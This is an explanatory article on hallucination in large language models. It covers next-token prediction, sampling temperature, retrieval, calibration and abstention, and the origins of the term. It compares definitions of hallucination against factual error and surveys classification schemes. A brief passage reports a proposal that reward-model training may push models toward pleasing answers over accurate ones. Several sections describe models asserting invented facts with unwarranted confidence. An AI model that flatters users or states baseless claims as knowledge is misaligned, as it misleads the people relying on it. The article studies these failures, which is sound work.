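# Knowledge hallucination in generative AI: how it differs from factual error and how it might be governed

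## What hallucination means and how a language model comes to answer

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an answer that a system presents as knowledge without an adequate basis for it. People mostly use the term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These programs learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to write replies to questions. A model can give the year of a battle correctly and then, in the same tone, describe a court case that never took place. Researchers disagree on whether a baseless answer must also be false to count as a hallucination. Factual error is the wider category, since it includes mistakes such as a misprint in a railway timetable, which nobody would call a hallucination.

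Galactica, a model Meta built for scientific work and released in November 2022, produced an early and typical case of hallucination. When a user asked it to draft a paper on creating avatars, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in that area. Meta withdrew the model after two days, partly because of its inaccuracy.

A reader cannot catch such a reference just by looking at it, because the model has processed many real citations and reproduces their form equally well whether or not the paper exists. Freethought Blogs' *Two kinds of LLM hallucinations* points out that people are used to picking up uncertainty in one another, but language models often give no sign of it. The legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add that hallucinated text can be persuasive and fit its context while conveying distortions that the usual accuracy checks miss.

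Even readers who expect a hallucination can be unsure whether an answer is false. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. The reply, which included citations, was so plausible that Kubacka went back to check whether the phrase named something real. Readers may be part of the problem. In *技术与文化*, an essay on technology and culture, Cao Yongping (曹咏萍) attributes the acceptance of hallucinated text to the authority people grant to technology in advance, and to mental inertia when there is too much information to sift.

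### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called next-token prediction, and it is repeated many times to produce a whole answer. Many current models write out a long passage of working before the answer, using the same procedure.

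*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The right answer is Jon Fosse, and the hallucinated answer is Haruki Murakami, "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "The prize went to" a model gives 50% to "Jon", 30% to "Haruki" and 20% to "Annie" (Annie Ernaux won the year before). In three runs out of ten the software picks "Haruki". "Murakami" is then almost certain to come next, and the most probable continuation is a description of his novels. That description is accurate, so one unlucky pick has produced a fluent sentence that is half true.

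The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer's software runs through the training text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make each token that came next in the text a little more probable. A model trained on thousands of passages about Fosse's prize will end up giving "Jon" a high probability. In that sense the fact is stored in the weights, though nobody entered it directly. Researchers call knowledge stored this way parametric knowledge.

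Unlike a database, which returns nothing when a record is missing, a language model always has a next token to pick. A fact that appeared once in the training text, or never, leaves a faint trace or none, but the probabilities of the possible next tokens still add up to 100%. The model produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens probable enough at that point. Xu and Hu (徐 and 胡, 2025), in *The Study on Generation Mechanism and Collaborative Governance Path of AI Knowledge Hallucinations*, make much the same point when they describe the algorithm's core aim as producing statistically plausible text, whether or not it is true.

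Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University, divides ChatGPT's training into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a stage that uses a reward model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. The reward model is a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, that gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the first model further so that its answers score higher.

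This later training makes a model far more useful, but a person comparing two answers can judge their clarity and tone more easily than check their facts. Xu and Hu suggest that a reward model may therefore favour user satisfaction over accuracy and push the system towards pleasing answers. They propose this mechanism but do not measure it.

Picking a token is a separate step called sampling, which developers can tune, mainly by setting a number T called the temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 100%. In the Nobel example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "Jon" from 50% to about 66% and lowers "Haruki" from 30% to about 24%. At temperatures near zero, the software picks "Jon" almost every time. A temperature of 2 brings the two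 probabilities closer together, to roughly 42% and 32%.

Yu, Jin and Su (喻, 金 and 苏, 2026), in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, treat temperature as a way of trading accuracy against creativity, and argue that people should tolerate more hallucination in some settings than in others. But a low temperature helps with the Nobel question only because the right name was already the most probable. If "Haruki" had been more probable, a temperature near zero would have produced Murakami on every run, and that consistency would have made the wrong answer look like knowledge.

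The last step, retrieval, is optional. The software searches the web or a collection of documents, then places what it finds in the model's input with the question. The model still predicts tokens one at a time, but its input may now contain the answer. Freethought Blogs describes retrieval as turning a knowledge task, where the model has to draw on its weights, into a processing task, where it has to work with text it has been given.

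Processing tasks also go wrong, for example when a search supplies a bad document. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, once drew on a joke from the forum Reddit and advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off a pizza to add glue. In February 2025, according to the commentary *New sources of inaccuracy*, the same feature cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

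A model can also depart from a good source. In another constructed example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the user places on the east coast above New York. The retrieved article describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million.

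### Abstention and calibration

A model that has little basis for an answer might abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reporting 90% confidence on 50 of them and 40% on the other 50. If it is well calibrated, about 45 answers in the first group and 20 in the second are right, for a total of 65 right and 35 wrong. If its developer then makes it abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gives about 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and abstains on the other 50 questions. The rule removes about 30 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, which is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but probably not for a pub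 quiz.

A second model also gets 65 of the 100 right, but it reports 90% confidence on every answer, so it is overconfident by 25 points. No answer falls below the threshold, so the rule has no effect, and the user receives all 35 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 90%.

For abstention to work, confidence has to be lower where the model is more likely to be wrong, and good calibration on average does not guarantee this. A third model might report 65% confidence on every question and get 65% right. It would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the rule would still be useless because the model's confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

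"Confidence" can mean the probabilities that a model computes for its tokens or the certainty that its answer expresses in words, and the two can differ. A token's probability also isn't simply the chance that a claim is true. A model may split its probability among "Fosse", "Jon Fosse" and "the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse", so that each wording looks doubtful even though all three give the same answer.

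### Where the word came from

"Hallucination" originally had a positive meaning in computer vision, where it referred to adding plausible detail to an image, such as making a sharp face out of a blurred one. Eric Mjolsness introduced the term in a 1986 doctoral thesis. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to language in a 2015 blog post, describing a small text-generating network that had produced an incorrect citation link, an early example of an invented reference.

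The term "hallucination" became established in text research through work on machine translation. Liu and colleagues trace this use to 2019 work by Lee and colleagues, who found that small changes to an input sentence could make the translation lose all connection with it. Such output counted as a hallucination because it was unrelated to its source, whether or not it was true.

Research on summaries also compared the output with a source, but applied a stricter test. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was correct. Freethought Blogs gives the example of a paragraph about COVID-19 clinical trials that never mentions China, and a summary that adds that China has started trials. China may have done so, but the summary still contains a hallucination because its writer was supposed to work from the paragraph.

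Then people began asking models open questions without supplying a document, so answers had to be compared with facts about the world instead of a source text. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". ChatGPT followed in November 2022, newspapers began using the word, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense. By then most of the public understood a hallucination to be a false statement that a chatbot made confidently. Researchers have since extended the term to wrong descriptions of images and to unfounded actions by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

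The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use and still cause confusion. Surveys list a model's excessive reliance on parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights, as one cause of hallucination. Freethought Blogs notes that this makes sense only for processing tasks, where the model should have relied on the document but drew on its weights instead. The explanation is baffling to someone who has asked a chatbot a question without providing a document, because the model had only its weights to draw on.

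Many people dislike the word "hallucination", often because it suggests a mind that perceives things, and several alternatives are in use. "Confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it means filling gaps in memory with invented material. The US standards body NIST uses it for hallucination in general. "Fabrication" is plainer. Three University of Glasgow philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Their article, published in June 2024, had more than 400,000 reads within a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024). Those who prefer "mirage" want a term that describes hallucination as a predictable product of data and design, without suggesting a disordered mind.

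### The Chinese term 知识幻觉

Chinese writing on AI governance has its own term, 知识幻觉 (*zhishi huanjue*), literally "knowledge hallucination". Chen Wanqiu and Luo Yiren use it in the title of a 2024 article, 《生成式人工智能的"知识幻觉"及其风险治理探论》, roughly "On the 'knowledge illusion' of generative AI and the governance of its risks". The article appeared in 上海市社会主义学院学报, the journal of the Shanghai Institute of Socialism (no. 4, pages 38–51). Xu and Hu cite it when they argue that limits and misdirected aims in data, algorithms and users create the conditions for hallucination.

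Xu and Hu translate 知识幻觉 as "knowledge hallucinations" and define it as content that is fluent but does not match the facts, including content with logical errors or muddled concepts. They compare it to a student who makes up an exam answer that looks complete but is full of flaws. The definition emphasizes falsehood more than the lack of a basis for a claim. They then count departures from instructions or context as a type of knowledge hallucination, which does not quite fit the definition, since an answer can ignore its instructions and still be true.

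The terminology is unsettled in Chinese, as it is in English. *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究*, a study of AI-generated disinformation, uses 幻视, which literally means "visual hallucination". Wang and Zhang (王 and 张, 2026), in *AI for Science中的机器幻觉*, use 机器幻觉, "machine hallucination", when discussing scientific research.

The English rendering of 知识幻觉 as "knowledge illusion" can mislead, because psychologists already use that phrase for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the world. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until a child asks them to explain it. Xu and Hu use 知识幻觉 to mean a fault in what a model produces, regardless of what the reader believes about it.

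## What separates a hallucination from a factual error

A checker can identify a factual error by comparing a statement with the facts. Calling the same statement a hallucination adds a claim about where it came from or how the model expressed it, and researchers disagree about what to claim. Some require only that the statement have no basis. Others require that it be false, or both false and confidently expressed. Philosophers have also asked whether the statement went beyond the model's evidence, and whether truth played any part in producing it.

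An invented example helps compare these views. A town's public library has four branches. It had three until last spring, and a local newspaper once misprinted the number as five. A user asks a chatbot how many branches there are without supplying a document. "Three", "five" and "six" are all factual errors, but under some definitions only "six" is a hallucination, while under others even the correct answer, "four", can be one.

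### True statements without a basis

The oldest criterion is grounding, meaning support in a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) applied it to summaries. In one example, an article about a London mayoral election doesn't mention the year, but a model's summary and one written by a person both correctly date the election to 2016. The study reported no consensus on whether a summary may contain such additions.

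Hallucinations that are true turned out to be common. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries written by the model BART. About two thirds of the items followed from the article. Another 441 did not follow from it but were true, and 421 did not follow from it and were labelled "non-factual". The remaining 55 misused something in the article. In one of the true additions, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Cao and colleagues thought readers would welcome the extra detail, so they trained a summariser to avoid only the non-factual additions.

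Their near-even split depends partly on a labelling rule. The annotators marked an item non-factual when they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it, so some of the 421 may be true.

When a chatbot answers from its weights, there is no source document to check the answer against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the grounding criterion by treating the training data as the source. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the training data or the text the user supplied, and it treats factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as a separate problem.

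Two of their examples show how hallucination differs from factual error. In the first, a user asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. This is wrong because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is factually correct but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

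By the same reasoning, a model hallucinates if it has read nothing about the library and happens to guess "four", but not if it repeats the "five branches" it learned from the misprint.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to settle what is true, which can be difficult or controversial. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and credits 2024 work by Augenstein and colleagues with the argument that checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination only requires comparing the output with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

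In practice that comparison is hard to make. Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data, and even a complete copy would not show whether a particular "four" came from a passage about the library or from a lucky guess. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing some questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and writing others about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, since no training text could support a description of that shop. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it does not help someone who asks an ordinary question and cannot tell where the answer came from.

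The criterion is also lenient, because Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. For a model trained on much of the web, a single unreliable forum post might be enough to keep a false claim from counting as a hallucination.

### False by a stated standard

Liu and colleagues hold that a claim must be false to count as a hallucination, but they want evaluators to specify what they are judging it against. They begin with an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

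Their solution is to make the standard of truth part of the definition. It has these components:

- The reference world, *W*, is whatever decides what is true. Formally it is a triple (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* the set of possible interaction histories, such as instructions and dialogue, and *R* the rules for which combinations are allowed. A document, a database or a chess game can serve as *W*.
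- The view function, *V*(*W*, *x*), picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input *x* and available to the model.
- The conflict policy, *P*, settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function, *T*(*x*, *c*), uses *W* and *P* to mark each separate claim *c* as true, false or unknown.

An output is a hallucination if and only if it contains at least one claim that the truth function marks false. In the Holmes case, if the passage is the reference world and overrides outside knowledge, "Holmes has no address" is false and the reply is a hallucination. If the real world is the reference and overrides the passage, the same sentence is true. The two researchers used different standards without stating them.

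The definition also covers software agents that act on a user's behalf. In one example, an agent has to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click a Submit button. Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the agent's action implies a button that does not exist. They would call it a planning error if the agent had read the form correctly and then chosen the wrong button.

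For ordinary questions, though, the definition barely distinguishes hallucination from factual error. If the real world is the reference, "three", "five" and "six" branches are all false and therefore all hallucinations. Liu and colleagues try to separate the two by reserving "hallucination" for errors in a model's picture of the world, excluding cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but training has pushed it to sound sure. But the formal definition has no term for what happens inside the model, so the truth function marks "six" as false whether the number came from a wrong association in the weights or from a trained habit of sounding sure.

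A more serious gap concerns claims that nobody can check. In the Freedonia example, the retrieved article rules out a real capital, so "Freedstadt" counts as false. The article gives no population, so the claim of two million people is "unknown" and does not count against the model, although the model made up both details in the same way. A model that invented only uncheckable details would therefore have a perfect record, even though Cao and colleagues' annotators would have marked those details non-factual.

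Liu and colleagues accept this consequence, since they do not want evaluators to assume that an unverifiable claim is a hallucination. They favour tests in settings such as chess, where a full record of the board leaves little unknown. An evaluator can also leave fewer claims unverifiable by choosing a reference so complete that any claim missing from it must be false. With a complete register of court decisions, for example, an evaluator can establish that an invented precedent is false. No such register exists for private conversations, such as a minor official's remarks over dinner decades ago.

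### Wrong without a warning

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so an answer of "six" is confident unless the model adds a qualifier such as "but I'm not certain."

They give two reasons. Many earlier definitions required a hallucination to be plausible, but current models write fluently by default, so that requirement excludes almost nothing. A confident wrong answer is also more dangerous because readers have no cue to check it.

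Kim and colleagues studied how other researchers defined "hallucination" by collecting the 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Thirty-two papers (35%) defined it as a confident or plausible error, while 36 (40%) counted any factual error, however the model expressed it. Another 19 (21%) defined it as output that departs from a supplied text, and the remaining 4 defined it as output that contradicts itself.

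Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so themselves. The sample is small, and people who care about definitions may have been more willing to answer. Still, the gap suggests that habit and convenience have shaped the measurements more than any considered view of what hallucination means.

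The audit's percentages are best read as approximate, because sorting papers by how they define hallucination takes judgement. For example, the audit puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues spend much of the paper arguing against that usage.

Kim and colleagues' formal definition also differs from the one they give in words. The formal version classifies each question by the model's answers across several wordings and settings. If the model replies "I don't know" to the original wording but answers a rewording correctly, the question counts as hallucination. If the model gives a flat wrong answer to the original wording, never gets the question right, and admits doubt under another wording, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. This may suit a study of what a model can be made to recall, but a user sees one answer to one wording, and the definition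 in words fits that situation better.

### Claiming more than the evidence allows

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) applies the idea of epistemic honesty to language models. An epistemically honest speaker makes claims in proportion to the justification for them, asserting what the evidence supports, qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what the speaker does not know. By this standard, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has done nothing wrong if the day stays dry, but one who tosses a coin and announces rain has done something wrong even if it rains.

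"Honesty" here does not depend on whether a model intends to deceive or how often it is right. Şenol and colleagues do not offer this as a new definition of hallucination, but it supplies a criterion that combines grounding with confidence. If a model has no information about the library, answering "four" without qualification expresses more confidence than its evidence supports, but answering "perhaps four, though I'm guessing" does not.

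Their scoring shows how awkward lucky guesses are to classify. They sort replies to questions that the model should have no means of answering into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers. One score measures restraint and counts every unhedged answer against the model. Another counts only the unhedged wrong answers against it. If 100 replies include 60 abstentions or hedged answers, 10 unhedged correct answers and 30 unhedged wrong ones, the model gets 60% for restraint and 70% for avoiding false assertions. The 10-point difference is the share of unhedged correct answers.

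Those 10 answers were lucky only if the model had no information to base them on. That is a safe assumption when the question concerns something the researchers made up. It is less safe for obscure but true facts, where Şenol and colleagues expect the model to have little access to the answer but cannot guarantee it. The warrant criterion therefore has the same difficulty as grounding, because someone has to establish what information the model had.

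### Indifference to truth

The three Glasgow philosophers who prefer the word "bullshit" think that sorting answers this way is the wrong starting point. Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, from the liar, who pays attention to it in order to hide it. The philosophers argue that a language model is indifferent in this sense whether or not it has a mind. It has no concern for truth if it has no intentions, and if it does have something like intentions, they are to produce convincing text rather than to tell the truth.

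Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* contrasts a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there. Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him what is there, but this time it fails. The article argues that a chatbot's false answer involves no comparable failure, because it comes from the same process as a true answer and nothing in that process checks whether either is true. On this view, a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

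Critics of the term "hallucination" also think it misinforms the public about how the technology works, encourages people to treat chatbots as human, and may shift blame from developers and users to the program.

One of several objections to the argument is that being indifferent, or even saying something, takes a mind, so a mindless program cannot do either. A philosopher who raised this objection proposed defining bullshit by procedure instead of attitude. On this definition, a system bullshits when it answers a factual question without having assessed the answer for truth, so a system that checks its draft against reliable sources does not bullshit. In October 2023 the same philosopher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, and it described the accident in detail. A month later it answered the same request by saying there was no record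 of such an accident. The two replies illustrate the difference the revised definition is meant to capture, though they cannot show what had changed between them, if anything.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the Glasgow argument more completely, finding that its implications are implausible and its broader aims incoherent. Routledge also presents evidence that the language of bullshit undermines efforts to reduce harm in education. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* makes the case against the label for general readers and points out that Frankfurt's project was moral. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's mistakes.

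The claim that a model's output has no connection with truth also looks too strong. Kim and colleagues found that methods that read a model's internal activity can catch some wrong answers worded without any hint of doubt. This suggests that something inside the model bears on whether an answer is right. It does not show that a model cares about truth, and the Glasgow philosophers could fairly reply that this indifference was their point.

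A label that covers every output cannot separate hallucinations from factual errors, because it does not identify which outputs are bad. It does give people a reason to be wary of chatbots in general, which may be all its supporters want.

### One question, seven answers

The table applies the five criteria to the library question. Each row describes a hypothetical model with a different training history. The real world is the reference, and the correct answer is four.

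| Answer | Factual error? | No grounding | False by a stated standard | Confidently wrong | Beyond its warrant | Indifferent to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and right: "Four" | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Right by luck: "Four" | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented and wrong: "Six" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the misprint: "Five" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the source | Yes |
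| Outdated: "Three" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong but hedged: "Perhaps six, but I'm not sure" | Yes | Yes | Not covered | No | No | Yes |
| "I don't know" | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the invented, flatly stated "six" is a hallucination by every criterion. Most people also have this kind of case in mind when they use the word, which may explain how researchers have managed without agreeing on how to classify the other rows.

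The two answers of "four" look identical. Criteria based on grounding and warrant can distinguish them, but criteria that require falsehood cannot, because both answers are correct. The difference hardly matters for a single trivia question, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on a model next month, because a model that was right by luck will probably be wrong on the next question of the same kind.

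The criteria split the other way on "five" and "three", which are errors with a basis and so pass the grounding test but fail the tests of falsehood. In the warrant column, the result for "five" depends on the source. Repeating the town's own website would be reasonable even if the website was wrong, while repeating an anonymous post as fact would not. With "three", the model has good grounds for reporting the number as of last year but not for stating it as current. Şenol and colleagues likewise expect restraint on questions about events after a model's training data ends, whereas Bang and colleagues excuse the outdated Olympics answer entirely.

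Definitions disagree most about hedged answers. *HalluLens* makes no exception for hedges, so an unsupported "perhaps six" seems to count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" unless the model gives something checkable, such as a 70% probability. Kim and colleagues exclude any answer that expresses doubt.

The columns for "false by a stated standard" and "confidently wrong" are nearly the same here because the user supplied no document. With a document, they can differ. If the document about Mars is the reference, "Paris" is false by the stated standard, but it is hard to call it confidently wrong in the trivia-test sense, because a trivia test's answer key would list Paris.

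The broad definition, which classifies an answer by whether it has an adequate basis, comes closest to the warrant column. It counts a lucky guess as a hallucination but not an honest hedge. Its weakness is that users cannot see an answer's basis.

### What difference the distinction makes

A false answer from a chatbot does the same harm whether the chatbot copied it from a faulty source or made it up. A patient who receives the wrong dose, for example, is no better off if the figure came from a withdrawn leaflet than if the chatbot invented it. This is one reason some writers on governance treat hallucination as a form of misinformation. The origin of a false answer still matters to anyone trying to prevent more of them.

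The confidence with which a model states a falsehood also affects the chance of catching it in time, because a hedge prompts the user to check. Şenol and colleagues compare a model that reports having no reliable information about a drug interaction with one that invents a dose and attaches 80% confidence to it. Neither helps the patient, but only the second is likely to cause harm.

Even when an answer carries no hedge, looking for its source is more likely to expose an invention than an error the model picked up from somewhere. A user who searches for the library's six branches will find no source for the number, which is a clue that the model invented it. A user who checks "five" may find the newspaper that misprinted it and be wrongly reassured.

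The remedies also differ. Bang and colleagues point out that teaching a model to abstain when it is uncertain prevents unsupported answers but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can supply the missing facts. Liu and colleagues make a related point about the agent with the payment form. If the agent fails to represent an existing button, better calibration might lead it to report uncertainty about how to continue. That would avoid a false claim, but the payment would still not go through.

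The choice of definition can affect a reported improvement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging. It gets 55 right from knowledge and 5 right by luck, invents 20 wrong answers, and gives 20 outdated ones. It has hallucinated 40 times by the confidence criterion but 25 times by the grounding criterion, which counts the 5 lucky guesses and excludes the 20 outdated answers.

One developer retrains the model on newer text, which corrects all 20 outdated answers and changes nothing else. Confident errors fall from 40 to 20, while ungrounded answers stay at 25. Another developer starts from the original model and makes it abstain whenever it has no basis for an answer. Confident errors also fall from 40 to 20, but ungrounded answers fall from 25 to zero. Real interventions are never this clean, but both developers could truthfully advertise a 50% reduction in hallucinations even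 though their products would be quite different. The first would give users 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while the second would give them 55 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 25 abstentions.

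## How hallucinations are classified

A single hallucination rate combines failures that have little in common, so researchers try to separate them into types. Older schemes sort hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. Others trace the error to the training data or to a stage of the model's work, and the most recent test whether the model could have answered correctly if asked differently.

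### What the answer conflicts with

Researchers working on summaries drew the earliest distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor rules out. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) takes these definitions from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, who defined them for tasks such as summarising and dialogue. If a paragraph never mentions China, a summary that adds Chinese clinical trials contains an extrinsic hallucination. If the paragraph places the trials in Brazil and the summary moves them to China, the hallucination is intrinsic.

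Chatbots often answer without a source text to contradict, so Huang and colleagues proposed a replacement classification, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes. It separates failures of faithfulness, where an answer departs from the user's text or instructions, from failures of factuality, where it departs from real-world facts. In the Olympic examples, "Paris" is a failure of faithfulness because the document put the 2024 Games on Mars, and "Tokyo" is a failure of factuality.

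Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, use three categories and give an example of each:

- Input-conflicting: the answer departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with "my friend Hill", and the model writes about "Lucas".
- Context-conflicting: the answer contradicts something the model wrote earlier. A model introduces Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls the commissioner Stern, the name of Silver's predecessor.
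- Fact-conflicting: the answer contradicts established knowledge, or nobody can check it against that knowledge. A model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal. She was his wife.

The schemes overlap, and the same word can change its meaning from one to another.

| Example | Intrinsic or extrinsic, original sense | Intrinsic or extrinsic in *HalluLens* | Faithfulness or factuality | What it conflicts with |
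|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hill" becomes "Lucas" | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input |
| Summary adds Chinese trials | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input |
| Silver becomes Stern | Not covered | Unclear | Faithfulness | Context |
| Wrong mother for Afonso II | Not covered | Extrinsic, unless the training data support it | Factuality | Fact |

The Chinese trials change category because Bang and colleagues redefined both terms in *HalluLens*. They call an answer intrinsic if the supplied text does not support it, and extrinsic if the training data do not. The meaning of "context" also varies. Many researchers use it for the text a user supplies, but Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier output.

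Claims that nobody can check are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues count them all as fact-conflicting because they want a standard that people can apply, though they concede that an idea for a research paper is also uncheckable but harmless. Liu and colleagues, as the previous section explained, would mark such claims "unknown" and leave them out.

In *HALoGEN*, a test of 14 models on nine kinds of task, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of hallucination occur in summaries of news articles. They took 100 statements from the better summarisers that an automatic checker had flagged, leaving out ambiguous cases. In 83 the model had misstated something in the article, and in 17 it had added outside information. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those 17.

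Cao and colleagues' older figures show the opposite pattern. Of the 917 unsupported items in BART's summaries, all but 55 were additions. The two studies counted different things (names, dates and numbers in one, whole statements in the other), but the difference is large enough to suggest that newer models' errors in summaries come mostly from misreading the source, a problem that supplying a good document does not fix.

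Schemes also differ in how they classify responses that don't follow instructions. If a user asks for 100 words and gets 150, *HalluScan* (2026) calls this an "instruction hallucination", a third category alongside factuality and faithfulness, while other schemes classify it under faithfulness.

Test collections also differ in how finely they classify hallucinations. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of such collections and of methods for detecting hallucinations, finds that some record only whether an answer contains a hallucination, while others record how each claim relates to the evidence or use categories designed for one task. As a result, the labels for the same sentence in two collections can be impossible to compare.

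*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that all these categories describe how a text relates to a reference and ignore the reader. A hedged error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

### Contradicted facts and invented ones

"Factuality" still covers two rather different failures. A model can get a known fact wrong, or it can make up something about which there are no facts to get wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides factuality hallucinations by whether a reader could check the claim against a credible source. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, ask whether established knowledge directly refutes it. (They are not the Xu and Hu who wrote on 知识幻觉.)

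The scheme has 11 types of hallucination, seven for faithfulness and four for factuality. Two of the factuality types, recall errors and inference errors, are contradictions. In a recall error, the model gets a single fact wrong, as when it answers "Barcelona" to a question about where Lionel Messi plays now. In an inference error, it mixes up several facts, for instance by confusing two periods or reversing cause and effect.

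The other two are fabrications. In one, the model invents an entity. When a user asks why warm seas are turquoise, it attributes the color to the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater network of crystals that does not exist. In the other, the model invents a claim about something real, for example that Tsar Nicholas II and the British government held secret talks about a new monarchy in Eastern Europe.

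Xu and colleagues then trained a detector to tell the types apart. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert errors of a chosen type into correct answers. They trained the detector on about 90,000 samples and checked a separate test set of 2,248 by hand. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 100 and fall when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The last column gives the scores when the detector also received passages retrieved from a wiki database.

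| Type | Detector alone | With background passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall error | 36 | 38 |
| Inference error | 27 | 52 |
| Invented entity | 81 | 98 |
| Invented claim about something real | 70 | 88 |

The detector caught inventions far more easily than ordinary mistakes, many of which it labelled correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its limited background knowledge, but the retrieved passages barely helped with recall errors. The results support the earlier point that looking for a source tends to expose an invention. An important caveat is that GPT-4o wrote the errors on request, and an invention like "Sapphire Lattice" may be more conspicuous than what models invent unprompted.

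Fabrications may also be less common than other errors. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) analyses errors in the answers of one Arabic-capable model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Of the stretches of text marked as wrong, 58.9% contradicted a fact, 27.4% were inconsistent with the context and 11.1% were fabrications. The labels apply to stretches of text because one answer can contain both a wrong name and an invented source. Other models may well have a different mix of errors.

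### Where the error came from

A contradicted fact can have several origins. The model may have read something false, or read the truth and failed to reproduce it. Ravichander and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the training data contained:

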